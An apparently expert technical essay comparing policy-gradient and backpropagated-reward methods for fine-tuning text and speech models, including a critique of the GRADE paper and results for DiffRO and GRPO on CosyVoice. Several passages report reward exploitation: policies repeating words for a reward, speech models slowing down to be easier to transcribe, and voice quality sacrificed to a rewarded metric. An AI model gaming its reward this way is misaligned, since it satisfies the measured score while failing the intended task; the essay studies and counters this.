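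The paper tested the argument by varying how PPO trades bias against variance. PPO normally trains a value network, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the gradient relies on these predictions. At $\lambda=0$, PPO credits each token with the change in predicted reward that follows it, which is less noisy but biased when the predictions are wrong. At $\lambda=1$, it uses the reward the text received, and the prediction serves only as a baseline. Rewards were highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so accepting more bias to reduce variance made the results worse.

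PPO also clips its updates when the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the samples. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly. These results support the claim that noise is manageable for chat models whose answers are dozens of tokens long. They do not extend to reasoning thousands of tokens long, where He and colleagues measured noise that grows with length.

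It is less clear that concentrated probabilities explain the result. At the level of logits, the gradient of one token's log-probability has an average squared length of

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

which measures the noise that each token contributes for a given reward. It is almost exactly 1 for a random choice among 32,000 tokens. If the most likely token has an average probability of 0.6, it lies between 0.40 and 0.64. Concentration therefore cuts this noise by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5, which is useful but modest.

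The signal changes far more. Suppose only one token earns a reward, and that reward is 1. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that token's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Raising $p$ from 1/32,000 to 0.1 increases the gradient from 0.00003 to 0.09, making it about 2,900 times larger. This calculation leaves out the rest of the network, but it suggests that pretraining helps mainly because the model already samples good texts fairly often. That explanation also fits the failures of training from random weights and the slow progress of low-ranked tokens in the simulations by Choshen and colleagues.

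Concentration can also remove the signal. Subtracting the mean reward $\bar R$ for a prompt leaves the gradient unchanged, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a limit on its length:

$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta J\big\rVert=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\big\rVert\le \mathrm{sd}(R)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\rVert^2}$$

If nearly all the texts a model would write for a prompt earn the same reward, the standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(R)$ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even when that reward is low and a much better text exists. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, and found that a short phase of supervised training first can restore the gradient by making better texts likely enough to sample.

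This limit applies to the true gradient, not to the noise in its estimates. Taking more samples would only make the estimate of a tiny gradient more precise, and an unbiased pathwise estimate would have the same tiny average. A relaxation might still give a useful direction, because the slopes of a reward model also contain information about tokens the policy never samples, but that direction would have to differ from the gradient of the expected reward.

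### RLOO and GRPO

If the value network's predictions bring more bias than benefit, one can drop them and compare several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws $k$ texts and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each:

$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

With two texts, this reduces to half the difference in their rewards times the difference between their log-probability gradients. The update makes the higher-reward text more probable and the other less probable, by an amount that depends on the difference in reward.

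GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. The table shows the weight on the gradient of each answer's log-probability in a group of eight, when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Correct answers out of 8 | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
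|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same total squared weight, so prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves count for more than they do in RLOO. This partly offsets the shrinking gradient that Razin and colleagues describe. Under either method, the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, as do 53% of groups of 64.

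*Back to Basics* compares RLOO with other methods on summaries and dialogue. RAFT samples several texts and trains on the best one by maximum likelihood. The REINFORCE run uses the average of all past rewards as its baseline. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference text, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
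|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, 1 sample | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with two samples beat RAFT with four in two of the three columns. This fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's point about negative rewards, because RAFT discards low-scoring texts while RLOO uses them to lower the probability of similar ones. RLOO was also less sensitive to random noise added to the reward.

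The PPO results may understate what PPO can do. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's about 60, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. Still, the simpler methods did well with fewer components. PPO keeps up to four large networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network), while RLOO and GRPO need no value network.

### Rewards without a derivative

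A learned reward model has a derivative, so in principle developers could choose between the two gradients. Verifiable rewards and direct human ratings have none, which leaves only the score-function gradient. It also handles tools. Suppose a model writes a search query $y_1$, receives results $o_1$, and then writes an answer $y_2$. The log-probability of the whole exchange is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\log P(o_1\mid y_1)+\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1,o_1)$$

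The middle term describes the search engine. It does not contain the policy's weights, so its gradient with respect to them is zero, and training does not require a formula for $P$. Training computes the gradient only for the tokens the model wrote. A pathwise gradient would require differentiating the search results with respect to the query, and a search engine provides no such derivative. One could train a neural network to imitate the search engine, but the network's errors would enter the gradient.

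DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) made this kind of training prominent. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on supervised examples of reasoning. Programs determined the reward by checking answers to mathematics problems and running tests on code, and a further reward encouraged the required format. The model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME more than quadrupled. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this stage because it expected the policy to exploit them in long training runs.

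Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero started directly from a pretrained base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The base model already solved some of the problems, so groups of answers contained both successes and failures.

New variants have appeared quickly since then. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites Williams's original REINFORCE paper and later work, including several methods from 2025 such as DAPO, group sequence policy optimization and a version of REINFORCE that can reuse samples from older policies. These methods weight, clip or reuse samples differently, but they all multiply the gradient of a log-probability by a number derived from the reward. A developer can use the same estimator to train one model on unit tests, human preferences and web searches.

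### Rewards that depend on the policy's own weights

In some cases the policy computes part of its own reward. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri and colleagues (2024) have a language model write out its reasoning and then predict the answer from the reasoning alone, without the question. The reward is based on the log-probability of the correct answer, so it is high if the reasoning contains what the model needs. The same weights write the reasoning and predict the answer, so changing them changes the reward of a given text. The product rule then gives two terms:

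$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term is the usual score-function gradient, which makes useful reasoning more probable. The second term holds the sampled reasoning fixed and uses ordinary backpropagation to improve the model's prediction of the answer. Neither term differentiates through the sampled tokens, so this gradient differs from the pathwise gradient of a reward model.

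The second term can be the whole gradient. Let the two-token model's reward for A be $\log\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let its reward for B be fixed at $\log 0.5$. At $\theta=0$ the two rewards are equal, so the score-function term averages zero. The direct term is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, which averages 0.25. Training with the first term alone would miss this gradient. The KL penalty is a special case in which the reward depends on the weights but the direct term averages zero.

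The models that learned where to place token boundaries have the same kind of reward, because theirs is the log-probability they assign to the following bytes. The graders in *REAL* also combine sampled reasoning with a differentiable final step. A single model can therefore use both score-function gradients and backpropagation, as long as the differentiable part comes after the last sampled token.

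### Avoiding the choice

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on human comparisons without estimating a gradient through sampled text at all. It starts from the KL optimum, which expresses the reward as $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$. The term with $Z$ can't be computed, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. A standard model of human choice assumes that the probability of preferring $y_+$ to $y_-$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss

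$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\rho(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\rho(y_-)}\Big)$$

DPO takes both answers from a data set, so ordinary backpropagation computes its gradient exactly. In principle, it has the same optimum as training on a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. But it learns only from answers already collected, while a policy gradient also gets scores for the policy's new answers. In the comparison above, DPO did worse than RLOO in every column, though it was close on dialogue with Llama. Its answers there were also the longest, averaging 104 tokens.

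Distillation also avoids the choice between score-function gradients and backpropagation through the reward model. A student model learns by maximum likelihood from text written by a stronger model that has already been trained, so the tokens are fixed and the gradient doesn't have to pass through sampling. DeepSeek trained smaller models this way on answers from R1.

### What the ablations isolate

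Pretraining is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because training with the same kind of gradient failed from random weights and worked from pretrained ones. But pretraining is not always necessary. ScratchGAN learned to write short sentences from random weights using only score-function gradients, with a reward for every word and hundreds of sentences per update. Pretraining seems to matter most when the reward comes only at the end of a text and is zero for most texts.

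The win rates in the table are weaker evidence for using many samples than they appear. Going from one sample to two improved all three results, but it also replaced a baseline averaged over all prompts with one specific to each prompt. Going from two samples to four improved two results and worsened the third. The four-sample runs also trained on twice as many samples per prompt. These experiments therefore don't separate the effect of the better baseline from that of the extra data.

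When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the policy wrote strings of repeated words, even with a bonus for varied output. The estimator still worked in these runs, since it led the policy to text that the reward model scored highly. The fault was in the objective, which rewarded bad text. The models in the translation experiments learned from BLEU without a KL penalty. This evidence supports the penalty more as a protection against flawed rewards than as an explanation of why noisy gradients converge.

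Policy gradients can use rewards that have no derivative. No ablation can test this advantage, because backpropagation through the reward cannot run on such rewards. The advantage helps explain why developers settled on policy gradients, but it does not show that they are better when the reward model is differentiable. Testing that would require training the same pretrained policy on the same reward model with each method.

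## GRADE: backpropagating a reward into a text model

Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, compared backpropagation through the reward model with score-function gradients on a small scale, using the same reward model for both to train a pretrained model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GRADE, which backpropagates the reward through the generated text, scored higher than REINFORCE and PPO. This doesn't settle which gradient is better, because the runs ended at very different distances from the starting model, and the classifier that supplied the training reward also graded the results.

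### How GRADE generates text

The main version, GRADE-STE, uses the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and feeds its tokens back into the policy. For each prompt, the program works as follows.

1. The policy computes logits for the next token, and the program keeps the 256 largest.
2. The program adds Gumbel noise to these logits and applies a softmax at temperature $\tau$, which gives weights $w_t$. The token with the largest weight is the sampled token, written as a one-hot vector $D_t$.
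3. The program computes $s_t = D_t - \mathrm{sg}(w_t) + w_t$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a copy that backpropagation treats as a constant. The two copies of $w_t$ cancel, so $s_t$ has the value of the real token but the derivative of the soft one.
4. The program multiplies $s_t$ by the embedding table to get the policy's next input, and repeats these steps for up to 64 tokens.
5. The reward model scores the prompt and the tokens $s_1,\dots,s_T$. A backward pass then carries the slope of the score through every token into the policy's weights.

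The loss is minus the average reward plus $\beta$ times the average KL divergence from the reference model. The program computes the KL divergence at each position during generation and adds up the results.

The temperature doesn't affect which token wins, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which is largest. GRADE-STE therefore trains on ordinary samples from the policy, apart from the cut to 256 tokens, and the temperature affects only the gradient. In the earlier example where token C won clearly, a temperature of 2 gives A, B and C weights of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42. Both networks receive only C's embedding, but the backward pass uses the slopes of all three weights.

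After the cut, the gradient still covers 256 tokens at each position, but a token ranked 257th or lower gets no derivative from the reward, however much it would improve the text.

Nel also tested a purely soft version, which passes $w_t$ itself to both networks, so their inputs were far from real tokens. For example, if the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255, that token typically gets only about 11% of the weight in the soft token at temperature 2. Nel's schedule would have lowered the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, when the temperature was still about 1.82. The experiment therefore provides little information about soft tokens at low temperatures.

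### The film-review experiment

The policy was Qwen3-4B with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The reward model was the same Qwen3-4B, frozen, with a small classifier on top. Nel trained the classifier on 5,000 reviews from IMDB, a film website, and it correctly classified more than 90% of held-out reviews. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a review, at most 32 tokens long. Training used 16 continuations per step, or 4,000 in all, with $\beta = 0.1$.

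| Method | Best validation reward | Test reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE-STE | 0.686 | 0.763 | 2 hours |
| GRADE, purely soft | 0.587 | 0.590 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.654 | 0.617 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.573 | 0.510 | 1.5 hours |

Nel used separate reviews for training the reward model, training the policy, validation and testing, so GRADE-STE did not get its score by memorizing the test prompts. Its test reward was higher than its best validation reward, which Nel interprets as a sign of good generalization. The policy may also have improved between the last validation and the test, since Nel validated every 100 steps and tested at the end of training.

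The significance tests are weaker than they look. They compare rewards from the last 20% of training steps and give p-values below 0.001 for every comparison involving GRADE-STE. But successive steps of a run are not independent, and the tests measure only the noise within runs, not how much the results would change with another random seed.

The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it is hard to tell how much each of the four methods learned. REINFORCE's KL divergence from the reference model stayed near zero. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy within 0.01 nats of the reference model differs from it in average reward by at most 0.07. The untrained model may therefore have scored close to REINFORCE's 0.617, in which case PPO's training would have lowered the reward to 0.510.

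The reward model probably gave the soft version's blended tokens lower scores than it gave real text from the same policy. The training reward stayed around 0.35, but the policy scored 0.590 on the test with real tokens, and different prompts are unlikely to account for such a gap.

### Reward at a cost of ten nats

GRADE-STE's KL divergence from the reference model was about 10 to 12 nats. Nel attributes this to its low-variance gradient, which allowed larger effective steps. But the full objective subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$ this penalty is between 1.0 and 1.2, more than the reward of 0.763, so GRADE-STE's score on the full objective is between −0.24 and −0.44, compared with about 0.6 for REINFORCE. The untrained model has no penalty and its reward can't be negative, so GRADE-STE scored lower on this objective after training than before.

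A sentiment reward can be raised without moving this far from the original model. Suppose only a third of the model's continuations are positive before training, and every text scores 0 or 1. Drawing four continuations and keeping the best then raises the average reward to 0.80 without any training. That is higher than GRADE-STE's reward, and the KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model also ended up about 10 nats from its reference model, so the distance is not unusual. In their comparisons, however, people usually preferred its text to the original model's.

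Small steps along the exact gradient of GRADE's objective would not take that objective from a positive value to a negative one. Either the gradient was wrong in a way that mattered, or the KL divergence in Nel's plots is not the one in the loss. The measurement is also in question because Nel reports that PPO's KL divergence decreased over training, yet a policy that starts as a copy of its reference model starts at zero, the lowest possible value. PPO's curve may have risen early and then fallen, or the plots may show a noisy estimate.

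The test reward comes from the same classifier that GRADE-STE backpropagated through for 250 training steps. Nel reports no human ratings or measure of fluency, so there is no independent evidence of the text's quality. The score of 0.763 could mean that the reviews are more positive, or that the classifier scores the text highly for some other reason. REINFORCE had little chance to exploit the classifier because its policy hardly changed.

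### A quiet gradient can still be wrong

Nel reports that GRADE-STE's gradient variance was over 14 times lower than REINFORCE's. The figures behind this claim are standard deviations, 0.003 for GRADE-STE and 0.050 for REINFORCE, so the variance ratio is closer to 200. Neither ratio shows that GRADE-STE's gradient was more accurate, because accuracy also depends on bias. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* compares estimators by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

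In the two-token model at $\theta = 0$, the true gradient is 0.25. For a reward that is linear between tokens, the straight-through Gumbel-softmax at temperature 2 averages 0.107, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The score-function estimate without a baseline has the right average, but its standard deviation is 0.25, more than 11 times as large. For a single draw, the Gumbel-softmax has the smaller mean squared error, 0.021 against 0.063. Averaging over 16 draws, the number of texts in each of Nel's updates, reduces the score function's error to 0.004. The Gumbel-softmax's error stays at about 0.02 because nearly all of it is bias.

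A gradient that is too small but points the right way does little harm, especially with AdamW, the optimizer Nel used, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. A gradient that points the wrong way is much worse. For the wavy reward function used earlier, the same estimator averages −0.107 with the same small standard deviation, so it consistently points towards the worse token. Whether Nel's classifier is close enough to linear between tokens for the first-order approximation that Liu and colleagues describe has to be tested empirically, because it can't be determined from a standard deviation.

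The paper also states a proposition that, under "mild regularity conditions" on the reward, the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than the policy gradient. This can't hold at every temperature. In the two-token model with a linear reward, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the Gumbel-softmax gradient to 0.59, more than twice the policy gradient's 0.25. The inequality can also fail when the reward is steep.

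The gradient of GRADE's soft version had a standard deviation of 68.44, over a thousand times REINFORCE's, and its norm sometimes exceeded 200. Long products of slopes can produce this kind of explosion, and here it happened within 64 tokens. Training scaled large gradients down to a norm of 1, which limited the size of the updates but did not correct their direction. GRADE-STE's gradient passes through the same chain of tokens without exploding, probably because its slopes come from real tokens, which both networks had trained on, instead of from blends of up to 256 embeddings.

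GRADE-STE's rewards were less steady than its gradients. Their variance over windows of 50 steps was 0.055, about twice that of PPO or REINFORCE. Nel attributes this to continued improvement, but most of the variance must have another source, because even a steady rise from 0 to 0.75 over the whole run would add only about 0.002 to the variance within a window.

### The policy-gradient baselines

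Nel's experiments gave the policy-gradient methods little chance to learn. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million continuations to train their policy, while each of Nel's runs used 4,000. Nel also used the same learning rate for all four methods, although their gradients differed greatly in size and noise. REINFORCE's near-zero KL divergence could mean that its gradient was too noisy to be useful, or just that the run was too short for that learning rate.

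The REINFORCE baseline was a moving average over all prompts, which suits this task badly. The opening of a review often shows whether the writer liked the film, and the reward model scores the opening along with the continuation. If rewards average 0.9 for continuations of a positive opening and 0.3 for those of a negative one, a shared baseline of 0.6 reinforces nearly everything the policy writes after the positive opening and discourages nearly everything after the negative one. This adds noise without helping the policy find better continuations.

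RLOO and GRPO avoid the problem by using a separate baseline for each prompt. Nel discusses both methods but did not test them. RLOO beat single-sample REINFORCE and PPO in *Back to Basics*, so GRADE-STE may have outperformed only weak versions of the policy gradient.

### What backpropagating a reward requires

GRADE needs the reward model's weights, so it can't train on human ratings, unit tests or scores returned by an outside service. The paper describes GRADE as able to optimize any reward function, but its list of limitations rules out most external reward functions.

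The policy and the reward model must also share a vocabulary. If the policy writes "unhappy" as one token and the reward model splits it into "un" and "happy", the weights at one position don't correspond to any single position in the other network. Nel avoided this problem by using one base model for both. A developer with a reward model from another model family would have to retrain it or learn a translation between the two vocabularies.

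Backpropagating through generation also takes a lot of memory. Nel used several techniques to fit it on one 80-gigabyte GPU:

- keeping weights for 256 tokens instead of about 32,000, which reduces the storage for each soft token by a factor of 125
- recomputing the network's activations during the backward pass instead of storing them
- adding up the KL divergence during generation, so the program never stores the full set of logits
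- caching the reference model's keys and values, which need no gradient.

Even so, the program processed one text at a time and accumulated gradients over 16 texts. GRADE took twice as long as REINFORCE for the same number of steps. In equal time, REINFORCE could have trained on twice as many continuations or compared two for each prompt. Nel suggests that GRADE might still need less computation overall by converging in fewer steps, but did not test the methods at equal computation. These measurements also used texts of 64 tokens, and a reasoning model's answer of 6,400 tokens would require a hundred times as many sequential steps.

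### The NanoGPT experiment and other attempts

A hobby project had tried the same idea three years earlier. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern worried that vectors optimized against a reward model might not turn back into sensible text. He noted that a 2023 experiment with NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, "seems to work" using the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. He was probably referring to nanoChatGPT, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms dates to February 2023.

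The test was small, according to the project's code and description, which are reproduced on uithub. The policy was a two-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare, with about 25,000 weights outside its embeddings. A second network learned to predict whether a 32-token text contained the letters "and", and the policy trained on that network's output. After brief training, the policy produced text such as "hand hand thousand the thousand the hand hand hand hand thousand".

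The gradient clearly reached the policy and changed its output. One "hand" would have satisfied the rule that the reward network learned, but the loss had no KL penalty, so nothing discouraged the policy from repeating the word. The project's policy-gradient option lacked a critic, and the description doesn't compare the two methods. According to a comment in the settings, a hard-coded reward does not work with the Gumbel method, which needs the learned network's derivative. The developer wondered whether the method would scale to large models.

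GRADE partly answers that question, since it used a model with four billion parameters. Nel released the code, but no independent replication appears to have been published. A single positive result from one group is a weak basis for replacing policy gradients, particularly when the main comparison could be explained in several ways.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) also adds Gumbel noise when training language models, but does so to help models that reason in soft tokens explore different lines of reasoning. Its update is still a form of GRPO and does not backpropagate through a reward model, so its results neither support nor contradict GRADE's.

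Improving the estimator itself may help. Shah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax*, address the estimator's dependence on temperature by using separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes. In GRADE-STE, the temperature already affects only the backward pass, because the forward pass uses only the winning token. Nel used a single, nearly constant temperature schedule, so we can't tell from it which value would work best.

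### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The first test should measure the accuracy of GRADE's gradient, which doesn't require a full training run. With the policy frozen at several points in training, the score-function gradient averaged over a very large number of texts would closely approximate the true gradient at each point. The difference between this average and GRADE's average over many texts would show GRADE's bias, and the spread of the individual estimates would show the noise. Both estimators should use the same reward, KL penalty and set of allowed tokens. Repeating the test at several temperatures, and with ReinMax in place of the straight-through gradient, would show whether a better approximation removes the error.

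The training comparison should include RLOO or GRPO with several samples per prompt. Each method should get its own tuned learning rate, the same GPU time, and several random seeds. The comparison should also include picking the best of $N$ texts from the untrained model, since this takes little compute and may be hard to beat on a sentiment task.

Each method should then run at several KL penalties, so that one can compare rewards at equal distances from the reference model. A method that reaches a reward of 0.76 at 1 nat is better than one that needs 10 nats, if the text is equally good. A different classifier should also score the text, and human raters should judge its sentiment and fluency. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, which reproduces the set-up of an experiment with DPO, names a separately trained sentiment classifier that could be used for this. If GRADE's own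 reward rose while the other classifier's scores and the human ratings stayed flat or fell, the gain would be reward exploitation.

Text length matters most for whether GRADE could replace policy gradients in general. Runs at 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens would show whether GRADE's errors grow faster with length than the noise in the score-function gradient. A second version of GRADE could block the derivative through earlier tokens and keep only each token's direct effect on the reward. If this version matched the full one on short reviews but failed on tasks where an early choice determines a later answer, the difference would show what backpropagating through generation contributes.

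This is feasible at Nel's scale. Five methods, five KL penalties and three seeds make 75 runs, which would take 150 hours on a single GPU at two hours each.

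## Speech and DNA models trained through the reward's gradient

GRADE is one small experiment on text. Researchers have repeatedly backpropagated rewards into pretrained models for speech synthesis and for DNA and protein design, and Alibaba has built the method into a speech system. These models also generate discrete sequences, so sampling blocks the gradient as it does in text models. Researchers in both fields use the Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through the sampling step.

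### How DiffRO trains a speech model

In a speech system such as Alibaba's CosyVoice 2, a language model reads a text and writes speech tokens, each of which stands for a fraction of a second of sound. A second network adds acoustic detail, including the speaker's voice, and a third, the vocoder, produces the waveform. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, introduced DiffRO, which trains only the language model. The reward measures how confidently a speech recognizer can read the original text back from the tokens:

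$$R=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_{\text{rec}}\big(y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1},\,\tilde u_1,\dots,\tilde u_T\big)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_N$ is the text and $\tilde u_1,\dots,\tilde u_T$ are Gumbel-softmax samples of the speech tokens. As in GRADE, backpropagation carries the gradient of $R$ through these samples to the policy.

Speech recognizers ordinarily take sound as input, so Gao, Du and Zhang replaced the first layers of one with an embedding table for speech tokens and trained it on more than 13,000 hours of speech. Its error rate on an English test was 11.3%, compared with 8.67% for the original. They attribute the difference to information that the tokens leave out. Scoring tokens directly avoids running the two decoding networks during training. It also avoids comparing recordings, which is hard because samples of the same text sound so alike.

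According to the formula in *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), DiffRO's policy predicts each speech token from the text and the earlier tokens of an existing recording, not from its own earlier samples as in GRADE. Its samples go only to the recognizer, so no derivative passes from one token to the next, and the long products of slopes that can explode in GRADE do not arise.

The drawback is again that a token gets no credit for its influence on later tokens. This probably matters less in speech than in text. CosyVoice 3 uses 25 tokens per second, so each token covers 40 milliseconds, and the recording already determines which words are spoken and when.

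### Error rates and the comparison with DPO

Gao, Du and Zhang trained on about 10,000 texts, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. They synthesized audio for test sentences and had two other recognizers transcribe it. The table gives the error rates in percent. In the lower half, training started from a version of CosyVoice 2 that had been fine-tuned on recordings of five Mandarin speakers, which had made it worse in other languages.

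| Model | Chinese | English | Hard Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| with DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| CosyVoice 2, five speakers | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| with DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| with DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

This is better evidence than GRADE's because the recognizers used for testing did not supply the reward and transcribed finished audio instead of tokens. A policy that had only learned to exploit the token recognizer's errors would not have halved the error rate on Chinese.

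The comparison with DPO is weaker evidence about the effect of the gradient. For DPO, Gao, Du and Zhang synthesized each text five times and chose a better and a worse version by error rate and speaker similarity. DPO therefore trained on a fixed set of near-identical pairs and had a partly different goal, while DiffRO received a detailed gradient for every token.

The larger CosyVoice 3 models show similar gains. DiffRO improved the half-billion-parameter model most on Korean, where the error rate fell from 12.8% to 4.02%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the error rate fell from 1.12% to 0.71% on Chinese and from 2.21% to 1.45% on English. Recordings of real people had error rates of 1.26% and 2.14% on the same two tests. A recognizer transcribes the trained model's speech more accurately than human speech, so further gains on this measure need not make the model sound more human.

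Du and colleagues also found that DiffRO slightly reduced the similarity between the synthetic voice and the speaker it was meant to copy. On hard English sentences, CosyVoice 2's similarity score fell from 66.7 to 62.4. They describe this as a persistent "hacking" problem, in which the model concentrates on the rewarded quality and neglects others. When they rewarded emotional expression as well, the model expressed most emotions more recognizably, but its pronunciation could get worse.

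### Token scores and audio scores

Gao, Du and Zhang extended the reward model to predict emotion, age, gender and sound quality from speech tokens. Its quality prediction is a mean opinion score, the average rating that listeners would give on a scale of 1 to 5. They then trained the policy to produce speech of a requested quality, including low quality. To measure the result, they used the reward model to score both the policy's tokens and the tokens obtained by re-encoding the finished audio, and a separate network called DNSMOS to score the audio itself.

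| Requested score | Policy's tokens | Finished audio | Audio encoded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

When the target was 2, training with the gradient brought the score of the policy's tokens close to the target. The token score fell by 1.62 points, but the score of the audio, which is what the listener hears, fell by only 0.07.

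Gao, Du and Zhang explain that the policy learned to write noisy tokens, and that the later networks, which had trained on clean audio, removed the noise. Another possibility is that the tokens never described noisy speech and only received low scores from the reward model. The re-encoded scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because the audio was already clean when it was re-encoded. In either case, a reward computed before the last stage of a system can change a lot without changing the output. The researchers had requested the low score, so the policy wasn't finding a loophole by itself.

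The emotion results look much better, but the evidence for them is weaker. Accuracy on sad Chinese speech rose from 52% to 76%, and the model learned to add laughter and sobs. However, emotion2vec, the classifier that judged the emotions, also produced the emotion labels used to train the reward model, so any systematic mistakes it makes would count in DiffRO's favor.

### Policy gradients on the same speech model

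Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS*, made the most direct comparison of the two gradients in speech. They trained CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO and with GRPO, on the same texts and with the same KL coefficient of 0.1. GRPO drew eight samples per text. The similarity scores measure how closely the synthetic voice matches the original speaker's, so higher is better.

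| Method | Chinese errors | Chinese similarity | English errors | English similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.28% | 77.64 | 6.07% | 70.87 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 77.26 | 5.97% | 70.26 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 77.00 | 5.69% | 70.01 |
| Both | 3.78% | 77.04 | 6.24% | 70.13 |
| Both, filtered | 3.38% | 76.73 | 5.40% | 69.97 |
| Both, filtered, with duration reward | 3.33% | 77.37 | 5.28% | 70.41 |

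DiffRO removed more errors than GRPO in both languages but lost slightly more similarity. DiffRO was also steadier over long runs. All the methods improved on the starting model for the first 1,000 steps, but GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500.

Adding the GRPO and DiffRO losses together did worse than DiffRO alone. Some of GRPO's samples repeated the same tokens and never stopped, and backpropagating the recognizer's score through such a sequence could do harm. Gao, Li and colleagues therefore applied the DiffRO loss only to samples with above-average rewards. DiffRO's gradient then shows how to improve the samples that GRPO makes more likely. With this filter, the combined losses gave lower error rates than either method alone.

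Speech models trained for recognition accuracy also tend to slow down, because slow speech is easier to transcribe. To counter this exploit, Gao, Li and colleagues used a duration reward that penalized samples whose length differed from the group's median. They optimized this reward with GRPO, so they did not need a derivative of length.

The comparison still mixes two differences, because the two methods also used different rewards. DiffRO's reward is the log-probability of the correct text, which changes a little with every token. GRPO's was recognition accuracy, which changes only when the recognizer's errors change. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the reward by training CosyVoice 2 with GRPO and varying only the reward, which came from Whisper, a public recognizer that transcribes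 finished audio.

One reward depended on the character error rate (CER) and the other on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct text:

$$R_{\text{CER}}=1-\tanh(3\cdot\text{CER}),\qquad R_{\text{NLL}}=e^{-\text{NLL}/3}$$

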